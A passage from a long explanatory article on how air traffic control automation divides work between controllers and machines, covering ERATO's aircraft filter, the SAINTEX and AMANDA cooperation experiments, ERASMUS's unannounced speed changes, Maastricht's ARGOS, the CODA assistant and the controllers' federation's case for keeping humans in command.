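The argument applies as long as the machine needs a person at all, so it is hard to refute by pointing to better software. Carvell and colleagues noted that every system in operation still needed one in January 2026. The claim about skill is weaker, because Gaillard and Leroux measured neither how fast a controller's skill fades nor how much practice preserves it. Airline pilots use simulators to stay practised at handling engine failures, and a control centre could try the same with conflict detection. Withholding a function also creates a risk that controllers will miss conflicts the software would have caught.

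Not everyone in France agreed either. The paper from the French civil aviation school ENAC that blames past failures on a lack of serious attempts took the opposite position.

### What ERATO's designers found out about controllers

The project had seven phases. The researchers first modelled how controllers think, covering the executive controller, the planning controller and the two as a pair. They then looked for bottlenecks, where this thinking slows down or fails in heavy traffic. In phase three they used the bottlenecks to decide what the tools should do, and in phase four they used the model to decide how the display should present it. In phase five they put the model into formal logic. In phase six they turned it into an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, and in phase seven they designed the electronic assistants that controllers would use. Each phase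 had its own checks. The project ended with an evaluation of the controllers and the tools together, which Leroux counts as an eighth step in a later account.

A team that works in this order chooses functions based on what people find difficult. A team that began with the computer's strengths would probably have started with conflict detection.

Much of the difficulty turned out to be with timing. Controllers expect an aircraft to start its descent at about 10.42, not exactly then, and they spend a lot of effort narrowing down the estimate. Some of the information they would like is not yet available or never will be.

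Controllers assume that each flight will behave normally. For example, a controller might expect an aircraft going to Paris Orly to start descending about 30 nautical miles before a certain point. The controller does not know where this one will start, but ignores conflicts that could arise only if it descended earlier and concentrates on likelier ones. Gaillard and Leroux call these expectations together the default world, after a branch of logic that deals with provisional conclusions, which people withdraw if they learn of an exception.

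Controllers catch the exceptions by monitoring a few "sentry parameters", such as an aircraft's level. As long as these stay within the normal range, everything the controller has inferred from the default world still holds. If one leaves that range, the controller has to reconsider, because the unusual behaviour may have created new conflicts.

Often the controller can't yet tell, even from the default world, whether two aircraft will conflict. The controller then picks one or two parameters that will decide the question and watches only those. The rate of climb was one such parameter in the earlier example of flight IVB995.

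Controllers solve conflicts with a shared stock of standard patterns, which the designers call resolution frames. Suppose two aircraft are converging on the same point and one has to climb through the other's level. The controller can clear it to climb all the way and watch the radar, turn one of the aircraft, or stop the climb at a safe level until both have passed. The controller has room for an elegant solution when traffic is light, but when it is busy, the attention a frame requires becomes a main reason for choosing or rejecting it. Leroux described three strategies that controllers move between: "be elegant first", "be efficient first" and "safety first".

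This way of working has limits. In light traffic, a controller assesses a conflict and finds a solution in well under a minute. In very heavy traffic, this can take seven or eight minutes, because the controller keeps switching to other problems and has to rebuild the context on each return. The controller also pays less attention to the sentry parameters. Relying on the default world is normally efficient, but it becomes dangerous when the controller no longer checks it.

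Cooperation also suffers in heavy traffic. To work well together, two controllers need the same training, the same idea of what the traffic requires, and some attention to spare at the same moment. The last two are harder to maintain when the controllers are busy. Gaillard and Leroux mention many near misses in which one controller did not know that a task was urgent and the other assumed it was being handled.

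The designers reasoned that these mental processes work well on a small number of aircraft, so the tool should reduce the number the controller has to think about at once.

### The expert system and the filter

The first version of the expert system contained about 3,000 rules written in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. It used the same information as the controllers, from the flight strips and, when available, the radar.

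The program works out the default behaviour of every aircraft, much as a controller would. It then computes an "interfering aircraft subset" for each flight, made up of aircraft in certain or possible conflict with it and aircraft that would get in the way of a normal solution. The program judges conflicts using controllers' expertise rather than a purely mathematical calculation of distances. It took so many rules because the filter had to show every aircraft a controller working normally might need, and no others.

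The traffic in the following example is invented, and that definition was applied to it by hand. All seven aircraft fly level at 480 knots near a crossing point, and the controller has selected aircraft B. A and B are the crossing pair from the first section, which will pass about 2.8 miles apart in ten minutes.

| Aircraft | Level and position | On the display? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350, eastbound, 80 miles west of the crossing point | Shown | In conflict with B |
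| B | 350, northbound, 84 miles south of the point | Selected | |
| C | 350, northbound, 10 miles to the west of B | Shown | Obstructs a left turn by B |
| D | 340, westbound, 80 miles east of the point | Shown | Obstructs a descent by B |
| E | 350, eastbound, 90 miles east of the point | Hidden | Flying away from the problem |
| F | 390, southbound, 80 miles north of the point | Hidden | Normally starts its descent 30 miles after the point |
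| G | 280, westbound, 80 miles east of the point | Hidden | Passes 7,000 feet below |

C is not on course to conflict with any aircraft, so a program that looked only for conflicts would not flag it. The controller still needs to see C, because if B turned 5 degrees left to pass behind A, it would come within 5 miles of C after about seven minutes, before it had passed A. Descending to level 340 would put B in conflict with D. With the other three aircraft out of the way, the controller can easily see that B could climb to 360 instead.

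The filter has cut 21 pairs of aircraft to 6, and the reduction is larger in real traffic. Gaillard and Leroux report that even with more than 25 aircraft in a sector, the largest subsets contained no more than 12. Going from 25 aircraft to 12 reduces the number of pairs from 300 to 66. They estimate that a controller can efficiently handle at most about 15 aircraft.

Several other functions used the filtered picture. With the extrapolation function, the controller dragged an aircraft along its route with the mouse, and all the others moved to where they would be at that moment. The designers chose this because controllers think about the future in terms of place. Controllers who were asked when they would act on an aircraft tended to point and answer "there". A simulation function let controllers try out a climb or a direct route before giving the instruction. They could also mark the spot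 where they meant to turn an aircraft, and a warning appeared when it arrived there. To help the pair work together, either controller could send a filtered picture to the other, whose assistant held it until there was time to look.

The "reminder" was a window with a label for each problem, arranged by urgency. All controllers see about three-quarters of problems the same way. They divide the rest differently, and into smaller pieces when they feel busier, so the software proposed small pieces by default. A controller with time to see them as one large problem would also have time to join the labels.

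### Why the original design did not announce conflicts

The expert system had to identify conflicts to compute its subsets, but the designers chose not to show those conflicts on the screen. Gaillard and Leroux reasoned that controllers who were not given the answer would have to use all their mental processes to assess the situation. This would maintain their skills and better prepare them for events the software's designers had not foreseen. Controllers would also perform better than before, because each process would involve fewer aircraft.

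In the invented example, the controller who selects B sees A, C and D but is not told that A is the one in conflict. Working that out takes some thought, though far less than it would with six other aircraft on the screen. In his EUROCONTROL paper, Leroux described the expert system's job as helping the controller to formulate the problem, not to solve it. He expected the machine to make operators feel more powerful and no longer excluded from decisions. On the National Research Council's scales, ERATO ranked high on information but stayed at level 1 on decisions.

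The reminder did not fully fit this principle. Its labels stood for conflicting situations, and the software proposed most of them. A controller who read a new label learned that some aircraft needed attention, and roughly how soon, without having searched for them. Leroux answered that the labels were only a draft, which the planning controller would correct and adapt for the executive. That kept the planner thinking if the planner checked the draft rather than simply accepting it. So the original ERATO withheld conflict detection less strictly than the argument for withholding it implies.

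### Could the filter hide the aircraft that matters?

A filter may leave out something important, and the designers took this objection seriously. A common remedy is to let the operator call up the full set of data, but Leroux rejected it for this kind of filter. He did not explain why, but a controller who does not suspect that an aircraft is missing has no reason to look for it.

The designers initially made the expert system cautious. It assumed a wider range of normal behaviour than a controller would, so it sometimes displayed an aircraft that turned out not to matter. One or two extra aircraft did no harm as long as the total stayed below 15. In the invented picture, a cautious rule might well show F in case it descended early.

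They also had the software monitor for aircraft behaving abnormally, warn the controller and update the display. This copies the sentry parameters, except that a computer keeps checking when the sector gets busy.

Controllers can be unpredictable as well. They might make a mistake or find a solution outside the rules, and no set of rules could contain everything that all controllers know. The designers therefore treated the expert system as a default model of the controller too. The software compared the positions of all the aircraft with those that normal control could produce. If they did not match, an alarm alerted the controller that the earlier filtering no longer applied.

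This is a good reply, but it moves the risk from the filter to the alarm. If the controller has moved B up to level 360 and F then starts its descent early at 2,000 feet a minute, F will be at level 370 after one minute, only the minimum 1,000 feet above B. If this happens as the two aircraft meet, the software has to detect the descent, raise the alarm and redraw the picture within that minute, and the controller has to react to an aircraft that was not on the filtered display. A controller with an unfiltered display might have had F in mind all along, though according to the designers' own model a busy one would not.

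The idea is harder to apply in bad weather. When a line of storms makes most aircraft in a sector deviate, very little is normal, so the alarms come just when the controller has no time for them. Gaillard and Leroux saw this danger and wrote that the system had to be accurate enough not to overwhelm controllers with warnings, and that controllers' trust in it would depend on how well the alarm worked.

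In 1994 the designers had not yet validated the expert system. It had handled the most common problems, which are the least likely to expose a gap in the rules. As a hypothetical example, if a filter left out a relevant aircraft once in 10,000 selections and the controllers in a centre made 5,000 selections a day, one of them would see an incomplete picture every other day on average. A test on typical traffic could easily miss a fault that rare. The designers planned to have two separate teams examine the module, one for its technical dependability and one for its effect on people.

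### What controllers did with it

CENA's researchers checked their model of the controller by watching controllers work through simulations of demanding traffic and listening to their comments. By 1994 they had also presented the tools and the thinking behind them to more than 180 fully qualified controllers. That is a lot of consultation for a research project, but the researchers could not learn from presentations how controllers would use the tools at work.

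Later experiments examined how controllers used ERATO. *Advanced decision aids for Air Traffic Controllers*, listed under Bressolle's name in the ATM Seminar's *Programme for the 3rd USA/Europe Research and Development Seminar* (2000), reports that controllers used the system in ways its designers had not expected and developed various working methods with it. Bressolle traced part of this to the default world. Relying on what normally happens saves the controller effort but leaves a mental picture that needs updating when events turn out differently. The study aimed to understand how controllers used the main functions so that CENA could improve them, rather than to measure how much traffic controllers could handle.

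The unexpected uses matter for the design because the expert system contained a model of how controllers normally work, which the researchers had built by observing people without ERATO. If controllers change their methods once they have the tool, the model starts to go out of date as soon as the tool enters service. V. David Hopkin, a British human factors consultant, had warned the Luxembourg workshop of a similar problem, in which a person and an adaptable machine could keep adjusting to each other and never reach a stable way of working together. ERATO's rules did not adapt by themselves, so the remedy would be to keep observing controllers and revising the rules.

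The model of the controller was also applied to training. At the same workshop, Sylvie Figarol described a course to prepare controllers for PHIDIAS, a planned electronic workstation without paper strips. The course drew on ERATO's account of default reasoning and had controllers learn from natural traffic situations. Figarol planned to evaluate it with 50 controllers, after a first test with some from Brest, and expected them to fall into several groups that learned differently. She thought that the problem-solving part of the job would remain after the change of equipment, but that job satisfaction might decline somewhat.

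### Brest, Bordeaux and a different ERATO

ERATO took more than twenty years to get from the laboratory to a French control room. According to DGAC's *ERATO* (2022), a web page of the French civil aviation authority, the Brest centre completed the change to ERATO on 18 December 2015, although a video caption on the same page dates its controllers' use of the new environment from the summer of 2016. Brest, which handles traffic over western France, was the first French centre to go fully electronic, and Bordeaux followed. The Italian provider ENAV also adopted ERATO, and the French provider, DSNA, planned to build it into its next control system, 4-Flight.

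The deployed ERATO kept the filter, which still displays the aircraft the controller should consider, using predicted trajectories and rules of thumb taken from controllers. An inventory of control tools by SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, lists ERATO by its filtering and what-if function. But DSNA added other tools alongside it that do some of the thinking the designers had wanted to leave to people.

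The most important of these is the separation tool, SEP. It shows how close two aircraft will come and when, taking the wind into account. It displays the distance in one of three colours, which mean that no action is necessary, that the controller should monitor the pair, or that the controller should act. DGAC presents it as an advantage that controllers no longer have to estimate the distance, but Gaillard and Leroux considered estimating it part of the skill that controllers had to keep exercising. SEP does not propose a solution, so the controller still chooses between a turn and a climb, but now relies partly on the tool to judge whether action is needed.

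A second addition, the monitoring aid MONA, warns the controller when an aircraft departs from its cleared route or level. It resembles the original alarm but covers less, because it compares the aircraft only with its clearance and not with everything a normal controller might have done. Another alarm compares each flight with its clearance for crossing the Atlantic, and DGAC knew of no new case of an aircraft failing to comply since January 2016. DSNA planned to introduce a warning in 2018 for crews who enter the wrong level in the cockpit, for example 370 when the controller has cleared them to 380.

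DGAC does not explain why the design changed, but its description of SEP suggests one practical reason. SEP is meant to prevent losses of separation that occur when a controller has seen a conflict but has not done enough to resolve it. A filter does little to prevent that kind of mistake, since the controller is already looking at the right aircraft.

Serious technical failures soon after the switch at Brest postponed the planned increases in capacity and disrupted traffic well beyond the centre. Airlines complained that they had received too little warning, that nobody had coordinated a contingency plan with them, and that they could not find out when capacity would recover. For Bordeaux, DSNA involved the airlines, the neighbouring providers and the European network manager much earlier and published a timetable for restoring capacity. Delays were smaller there, and normal operations returned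 quickly.

At Brest, traffic in the first nine months of 2017 was 14 per cent higher than in the same period of 2015, yet DGAC reported fewer losses of separation. Managers could also set higher limits when they had to restrict the traffic entering a sector. The average limit rose by between 2 and 27 per cent in the ten sectors and groups of sectors that DGAC lists, and in one of them it went from 35.5 to 44 aircraft an hour. The total time under such limits fell by more than 60 per cent on the worst-affected sectors. Delays peaked during the transition in 2016, but in 2017 they were 10 per cent lower than in 2015.

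These numbers come from the organisation that bought the system and compare one centre with itself two years earlier. DGAC acknowledges that staffing measures and new ways of managing traffic flows contributed to the drop in delays. Brest also received the filter, the separation tool, the alarms and the electronic display all at once, so nobody can tell from the totals which of them helped. The results suggest that controllers can safely handle more traffic with these tools than with the old equipment. They don't measure whether controllers kept their skills, which was the reason for the original design. To find out, DSNA would have to take the tools away in a simulator and compare controllers who had used them for years with controllers who had not. DGAC's review after the change covers the related question of how controllers manage unusual situations, such as storms in which many flights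 leave their routes.

French researchers have also experimented with having a machine handle some conflicts entirely, to reduce the traffic a controller must deal with rather than give a clearer view of it. In 2026, Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues at ENAC and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR reported on CODA, a digital assistant for controllers. Its adaptive automation is meant to cope with changes in demand while preserving the controller's engagement, authority and awareness of the traffic.

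## Dividing the traffic between controller and machine

A fairly simple program can solve a conflict between two aircraft cruising towards the same point with no other traffic nearby. A conflict that involves a climb, a storm and a busy neighbouring sector is much harder. Supporters of dividing the traffic argue that a machine too limited to run a sector could still take the easy part of the work, leaving the controller more attention for the rest.

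Researchers at the University of Valenciennes in northern France began working on dividing traffic between controller and machine with the French civil aviation authority around 1990. Lemoine and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation between humans and machines*, also thought that sectors could not get any smaller. The group did not want full automation either. Annebicque, Crevits and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers Decisions*, objected that equipping every aircraft for it would cost too much, and shared the ERATO designers' worry about controllers' skills.

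### Advice or a share of the work

The Valenciennes group distinguished between vertical and horizontal cooperation. In vertical cooperation, the machine has the same information as the controller and gives advice, but only the controller can act on the traffic. In horizontal cooperation, both can act, and they divide the tasks. *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control* (Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, 2008) traces the distinction to Patrick Millot, a member of the group.

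Aircraft A and B, the crossing pair from the first section, will pass about 2.8 nautical miles apart. In vertical cooperation, the machine might suggest turning B 5 degrees left, and the controller would decide whether to give the instruction. In horizontal cooperation, the controller could leave the pair to the machine, which would turn B itself while the controller worked on something else. Automation would then be high for one conflict and absent for the next, so no single level on Sheridan's scale would describe the sector.

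Dynamic task allocation means assigning particular conflicts or flights to the human or the machine during operation. A controller could handle every conflict in a quiet hour and hand some to the machine in a busy one. The allocation is called explicit when people do the assigning.

Guiost and colleagues also used a definition of cooperation from the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc. Under it, two agents cooperate if each has goals and can interfere with the other's, and if each tries to manage that interference to help the other or the common task. Hoc accepted that the relationship might be only partly symmetrical.

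### SAINTEX, SPECTRA and the problem of two plans

The machine in the early experiments was SAINTEX, an expert system that could handle only simple conflicts. The researchers tested it on a large simulator with a radar controller, equivalent to the executive, and a planning controller, who also kept the radar controller's workload in check. They compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who assigned the conflicts |
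|---|---|
| No computer assistance | The controllers kept them all |
| Explicit | The two controllers decided which ones went to SAINTEX |
| Assisted explicit | SAINTEX proposed the division, and the planning controller could change it |

In the second arrangement, a controller has to notice a conflict, judge whether it is simple enough to hand over, and tell the machine to take it. By then the controller has done much of the work, and a busy controller may find it quicker to resolve the conflict than to hand it over. In the third arrangement, the machine proposes the division, which saves some of that effort, but the planner still has to check the proposal.

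Guiost and colleagues reported that the strategies of SPECTRA, the experimental platform for this work, sometimes clashed with the controllers' own and made it harder for them to resolve traffic conflicts. The results also showed that much depended on the controllers' trust in the machine.

The machine's plan and the controller's plan can clash even if both are sound. Suppose the machine's solution is to turn aircraft B left to pass behind aircraft A, but the controller is counting on that airspace to bring another aircraft around a storm. Assigning the conflict to the machine doesn't ensure that its solution will fit the controller's other plans.

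### AMANDA's shared workspace

The group's next project, AMANDA, aimed to prevent these clashes by reducing the machine's autonomy. Controllers chose the strategy, and a program called STAR worked out the details. STAR did not detect conflicts, so a controller first had to find the problem and enter it in the common workspace, a display that both the controllers and the program could read and add to.

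Each problem appeared as a cluster, which showed the aircraft involved, their closest distance, the chosen strategy and the instructions for carrying it out. Controllers could keep a cluster unpublished until they were sure of their diagnosis.

To resolve the running example, a controller would enter a directive for B to pass behind A. STAR would calculate the trajectories that followed this directive without creating another conflict, then propose one based on criteria such as the number of turns and the fuel burned. If the controller liked it, STAR could send the instructions straight to the aircraft, so the controller delegated only those instructions rather than the whole conflict.

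The workspace was meant to prevent contradictory decisions because STAR started from the controller's strategy, and both controllers could see what it was about to do. A laboratory experiment by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, which Guiost and colleagues describe, gave some support for this division of labour. On a task inspired by air traffic control, performance was best when people produced the solutions and the machine carried them out. When people and machine shared the decision, performance was worse than when either decided alone.

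Annebicque and colleagues report tests of AMANDA's second version with qualified controllers who were still working regularly. The simulated traffic was realistic but twice as heavy as normal. The planning controller entered the problems in every scenario, while the other tasks varied:

| Scenario | Chose the strategy for STAR | Delegated the instructions to STAR |
|---|---|---|
| A | No assistance | No assistance |
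| B | Planning controller | Executive controller |
| C | Executive controller | Executive controller |

With the workspace and STAR available, the controllers created 93 per cent of the clusters that the researchers had expected. They chose a directive or a deferred order for 75 per cent of these clusters, and delegated 63 per cent of those directives and orders to STAR. STAR therefore appears to have carried out the solution for roughly 44 per cent of the expected clusters (0.93 × 0.75 × 0.63).

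The controllers handled the doubled traffic without difficulty. They hardly spoke to each other, which the researchers took as a sign that the workspace contained what they needed. The simulator's short-term conflict alert never went off.

The test was easier than real work in one respect, because it did not simulate the neighbouring sectors. The planner could change any aircraft's entry or exit level without asking anyone, and so removed many conflicts before they reached the executive. Annebicque and colleagues acknowledge that this artificially lowered the executive's workload.

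Executives also found STAR's solutions disconcertingly efficient, because it aimed for the standard separation and the quickest return to the original route. In the running example, a turn of just over 2 degrees would keep A and B 5 miles apart, if nothing changed. To leave a margin, controllers wanted about 15 miles between them, which would take a turn of about 12 degrees. They also preferred turns of less than 30 degrees and allowed for uncertainty about climbing and descending aircraft, which STAR handled poorly.

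Another disagreement concerned aircraft that were not in conflict but might obstruct a solution. STAR added these "interfering" aircraft to the cluster, while the controllers regarded an aircraft as either part of the conflict or not. This raises a doubt about ERATO, whose filter also relied on interfering aircraft. How the software presents them may matter, because a controller can take a nearby aircraft into account when planning a turn without accepting it as part of the conflict.

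The researchers planned a third version in which STAR's trajectories would look more like those of controllers and the workspace would extend to neighbouring sectors. AMANDA had reduced clashes over strategy by leaving controllers to find every conflict and choose how to solve it, so it could not relieve them of those tasks.

### ERASMUS and changes too small to notice

ERASMUS was a project to remove conflicts before the controller began to think about them. EUROCONTROL led it from 2006 to 2009, and the European Commission funded half of it. The partners included the French provider DSNA, the avionics company Honeywell and universities in Zurich and Linköping. Gawinowski, Garcia and colleagues (2007) named three planned applications: subliminal control, an air traffic control autopilot and improved conflict detection.

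In subliminal control, the machine changes aircraft speeds by amounts too small for the controller to notice. *A simulation based study of subliminal control for air traffic management* describes the aim as imitating "lucky traffic", in which aircraft happen to miss one another.

The system needs each aircraft's onboard computer to send its predicted path. A program on the ground compares these paths 15 to 20 minutes ahead and looks for small speed changes that would remove any conflicts. It searches with a genetic algorithm, a method from the same family as the Falcon agent's.

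The program converts each speed change into a required time of arrival at a point on the route and sends that time to the cockpit by data link. A time works better than a speed because an aircraft holding a constant airspeed can still arrive early or late if the wind changes. The pilot accepts or refuses the request, but the controller sees neither the request nor the reply.

For the crossing aircraft, suppose the machine slows B by a fraction *s* of its speed while A carries on as before. A reaches the crossing point after ten minutes, when B still has 4 + 80*s* miles to go. The closest distance between them is then

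$$d_{\min}=\frac{4+80s}{\sqrt{1+(1-s)^2}}$$

| Reduction in B's speed | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 nautical miles |
| 3 per cent | 4.6 |
| 4 per cent | 5.2 |
| 6 per cent | 6.4 |

Reducing speed by 4 per cent removes the conflict, but 3 per cent is not quite enough. The 4 per cent reduction is within the limits in the ERASMUS project's *ERASMUS Final Report* (2009), under which the machine could slow an aircraft by up to 6 per cent or speed it up by up to 3 per cent. In the project's experiments, controllers did not significantly notice speed changes within a range of 10 per cent.

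Pilots, however, did notice the speed changes, because they had to approve them. They were comfortable with changes of up to 3 per cent but rejected 9 of the 22 requests for a larger reduction, in some cases because they thought the new speed was outside the aircraft's safe range. They took an average of 104 seconds to deal with a request. If B's crew took that long, a 4 per cent reduction would leave the aircraft only about 4.8 miles apart.

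The machine therefore has to act earlier. With 15 minutes' notice, slowing B by 3 per cent is enough to keep the two about 5.5 miles apart. Also speeding up A by 3 per cent increases the distance to 8 miles. The extra distance is useful because the program had to allow for errors in both predicted paths, and some of the project's simulations used a threshold of 8 miles.

### What the ERASMUS experiments found

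The project estimated that speed changes could remove about 80 per cent of conflicts. In one computer simulation with 4,031 conflicts, 570 remained when the program updated its solutions every three minutes, and 882 remained with updates every five minutes. These simulations assumed that every aircraft had the right equipment and a path predictable to within seconds.

In 2008, only 14 per cent of aircraft had even the basic function for meeting a required arrival time. The final report gives both 30 and 40 per cent as the share of conflicts the program would solve with half the fleet equipped. The project considered inaccurate predictions the main risk. A wind forecast error of about 10 knots could put an aircraft up to 20 seconds off its predicted time after 15 minutes, which is nearly 3 miles at 480 knots.

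In simulations, controllers from the Aix-en-Provence centre gave fewer instructions with ERASMUS than without it in all conditions, and reported less workload in heavy traffic. Researchers also recorded the eye movements of seven controllers in a realistic simulation. ERASMUS had medium to large effects on how far their eyes jumped between points, how long they looked at aircraft and how they spread their attention over the display. These changes were consistent with a lower workload, but the sample was small and eye movements measure workload only indirectly.

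These findings give weaker support to the project's claim that controllers could cope with 70 per cent more traffic. The simulations that tested controllers' capacity increased traffic by only 20 per cent, and an assessment based on existing conditions listed a potential gain of only 5 per cent in the number of flights a sector could handle. The 70 per cent figure relied mainly on the expected drop in conflicts.

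It also assumed that removing a conflict would stop the controller worrying about it. The project found that controllers saw no risk only when two aircraft would pass at least 15 to 20 miles apart. AMANDA's controllers had wanted a similar margin. ERASMUS could move some pairs out of the doubtful range between 7 and 15 miles, but A and B start too close together for that. Even with 20 minutes' notice and both aircraft at the speed limits, they would pass about 13 miles apart, so a controller would probably still monitor them.

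The designers had thought that ERASMUS would help by removing such doubtful cases. When an early experiment did not show that doubt increased the demands on controllers' attention, they measured workload and instructions instead. ERASMUS may therefore reduce workload simply by leaving controllers fewer conflicts to solve.

### Can a controller be responsible for what nobody shows them?

The designers maintained that subliminal control left the controller's responsibility and freedom intact. The controller could still give any instruction, and the pilot could still refuse the machine's request. International rules already let pilots vary their speed slightly without telling the controller, so controllers were used to some uncertainty about speed. ERASMUS would use that uncertainty to keep aircraft apart.

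Unlike a pilot's ordinary speed variation, the machine's speed changes have a purpose that the controller can accidentally defeat. Suppose the machine slows B by 4 per cent, and two minutes later the controller slows A by 5 per cent to fit it in behind a third aircraft. A and B will now pass about 2.8 miles apart again. Both instructions made sense separately, but the controller did not know about the first. The ERASMUS project observed this risk of interference in its experiments.

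This is barely cooperation by Hoc's definition. The machine can try to manage the interference, but the controller cannot without knowing what the machine is doing. The next update might correct the problem if there is still time and the pilots accept another change.

Controllers generally accepted the idea of automatic speed changes but split about evenly on whether they wanted to see which aircraft were involved, and the project left that choice open. Those who preferred not to know had a reasonable case, since a display full of machine instructions would give them more to monitor. But when the display marked these aircraft in an exercise, controllers feared being left with too few aircraft to move.

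Secrecy also created a security problem. The project's analysts considered the risk that an attacker would send a false instruction to cause a conflict. They rated it unacceptable without further protection, partly because the controller would not know the system had sent anything. They recommended encryption and checks on the sender's identity.

The project's final report also acknowledges longer-term difficulties. If the machine handled most conflicts, controllers would lose practice but still be in charge of the hardest ones. The report concludes that nobody could expect controllers to accept full responsibility if they no longer had full control, and it leaves the transfer of legal responsibility for later research.

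Hiding the speed changes is hard to justify if the controller remains responsible for separation. The system would still work if it showed an aircraft's speed instruction when the controller selected that aircraft, or warned the controller only when a new instruction would undo one of the machine's. Either option would keep most of the display clear and let the controller avoid the conflict between A and B. The project did not establish whether controllers would find either option less distracting than permanent labels.

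### Maastricht and the routine flights

The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which had removed its paper strips long before, chose a more visible way to share the work between controller and machine. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes ARGOS as the centre's vision for its next control system, which would show controllers conflict-free solutions, recommend the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. French researchers had studied an expert system for automatic control at night as early as 1989.

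The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC) wanted to fully automate separation in basic situations and to help controllers make and carry out decisions in complex ones. In its strategy slides, MUAC contrasted this approach with full automation, which it described as "developed by engineers for engineers".

*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes a plan to divide future traffic by flight, in which the machine provides the whole control service to routine flights of low complexity and the controller keeps the complex ones. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024) contrasts this with the traditional approach of gradually automating particular functions, such as conflict detection, for every flight. Dividing by flight gives the machine a job it can do from start to finish.

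Giving routine flights to a machine and complex ones to the controller is difficult because the two kinds of flight can meet. Suppose the machine takes 8 of the 15 aircraft in a sector. Of the 105 possible pairs, the machine controls both aircraft in 28 and the controller controls both in 21. In the remaining 56, they control one aircraft each. The aircraft in most of these pairs will never come near each other, but if two do, the machine and the controller need a rule about who moves which aircraft.

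A sensible allocation would therefore consider how much a flight interacts with others, as well as how simple its route is. In the earlier seven-aircraft example, G is an obvious candidate for the machine because it passes 7,000 feet below the problem. C flies just as straight but would be in the way if B turned left, so the controller might want to keep it.

Researchers at Delft were still working on the allocation rule in 2026. In *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Borst and colleagues explored the question with six professional controllers. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, a thesis completed in January 2026, presents a method that assigns basic traffic to the machine and complex traffic to the controller.

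MUAC involved controllers in ARGOS from the start. In its 2023 presentation *ARGOS*, the centre argued that automation would spare controllers boring work, let them handle more traffic with less stress and leave more time for simulator training. This training would partly answer the objection that controllers lose their skills. The centre had already used intensive training to keep controllers competent during the pandemic, when there was little traffic.

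By then ARGOS had reached prototype version 2.19. A separate decision tool, with a display inspired by TU Delft's research, entered service at Maastricht in March 2024. TU Delft (2024) reported that the tool helped controllers make faster and more intuitive decisions. The university was also working with the centre on a "virtual colleague". Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that ARGOS was not yet in service, and there was no public sign by December that this had changed.

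The German aerospace centre DLR started from the human team. Its *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents a "digital controller" for the 2026 Airspace World trade fair. This virtual partner is meant to let one person run a sector that would otherwise need two.

### CODA's rules and the controller's veto

The digital assistant CODA divides work between controller and machine by task rather than by conflict or flight. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR worked on it with a mainly French team at ENAC. Veyrié and colleagues barred the assistant from detecting or resolving conflicts and from doing anything else that directly affects separation. It may help with routine jobs such as changing a transponder code, assigning a standard arrival route or preparing a handover.

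CODA may support a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but not the same change to keep two aircraft apart. It therefore could not slow B to resolve the conflict in the running example, and it may not take over any task for a flight in a suspected conflict. Any task it does take over must have limited consequences and remain visible and reversible.

CODA has three modes. In Manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking a task and waits for the controller's approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it. The last two resemble levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale, but only for support tasks.

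The assistant chooses the mode from three measures: the complexity of the traffic, the load of routine tasks and the controller's mental state. The mental-state estimate can use physiological signals, such as brain activity and heart rate. CODA scores each measure from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the present and the near future, then combines the two:

$$S=w_c X_c+w_p X_p$$

Here $X_c$ is the current score, $X_p$ is the predicted score, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_p$ sum to 1. With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and predicted to become high scores 2.5. CODA uses the highest of the three results to determine whether it should offer more help. That result has to stay above a threshold for a set time before the mode changes, and the threshold for returning to a lower mode is different, so that CODA does not keep switching back and forth. If the estimate of the controller's mental state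 is missing or unreliable, CODA cannot enter Proactive-Strong.

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops at ENAC between November 2023 and October 2024. Participants included eight en-route controllers who worked as instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience, three student controllers and two engineering students. Only two of the experienced controllers attended each of the last two workshops, so the detailed requirements come from very few people. The workshops were meant to improve the design rather than measure its effect on performance.

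The controllers rejected the original five-second veto because they thought it was much too short. They said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still, and wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before CODA started it. They also asked to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead, because a change could affect their strategy for the traffic.

The controllers complained that they could not see what CODA was doing. They suggested putting a symbol beside any value it had changed and showing its actions on the radar display. They were less interested in continuous updates on their own mental state, and felt that a simple fatigue warning would be enough, with details available on request.

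Even for routine tasks, the controllers would accept the assistant only on certain conditions. They wanted training and a demonstration in 5 to 10 minutes of heavy traffic, and they did not want to spend the time they saved on checking the assistant's work. They also recommended using the assistant in moderation to keep their skills.

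## The case for keeping controllers in command

CODA bars its system from any role in separation, which is close to what controllers' associations want for every system of its kind. Their international federation, IFATCA, is a partner in the project. According to IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026), a group of its members has been working on automation and AI since 2022. One member is a controller at Maastricht, the home of ARGOS.

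The federation argues that anyone held responsible for a collision must understand the traffic and be able to act. It also argues that people who only watch a machine lose track of the traffic, so they take over badly when it fails.

### What the federation asks for

IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), a guide for its member associations, draws on the researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people and machines stay in control of complex work. A joint cognitive system is the controller and the machine, designed and assessed as one unit. IFATCA also counts the designer as part of that unit.

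To judge a tool, an engineer who treats the controller and the software separately asks whether the software found a conflict between two aircraft, and then whether the controller reacted. IFATCA would ask whether the controller and the software together kept the aircraft apart, including when storms made the software's predictions wrong.

The federation objects most to what it calls the left-over strategy, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the work that was too hard to automate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge criticised this approach in 1983. The strategy leads to the problem RAND foresaw with AERA, in which people have to take over in some of the worst situations.

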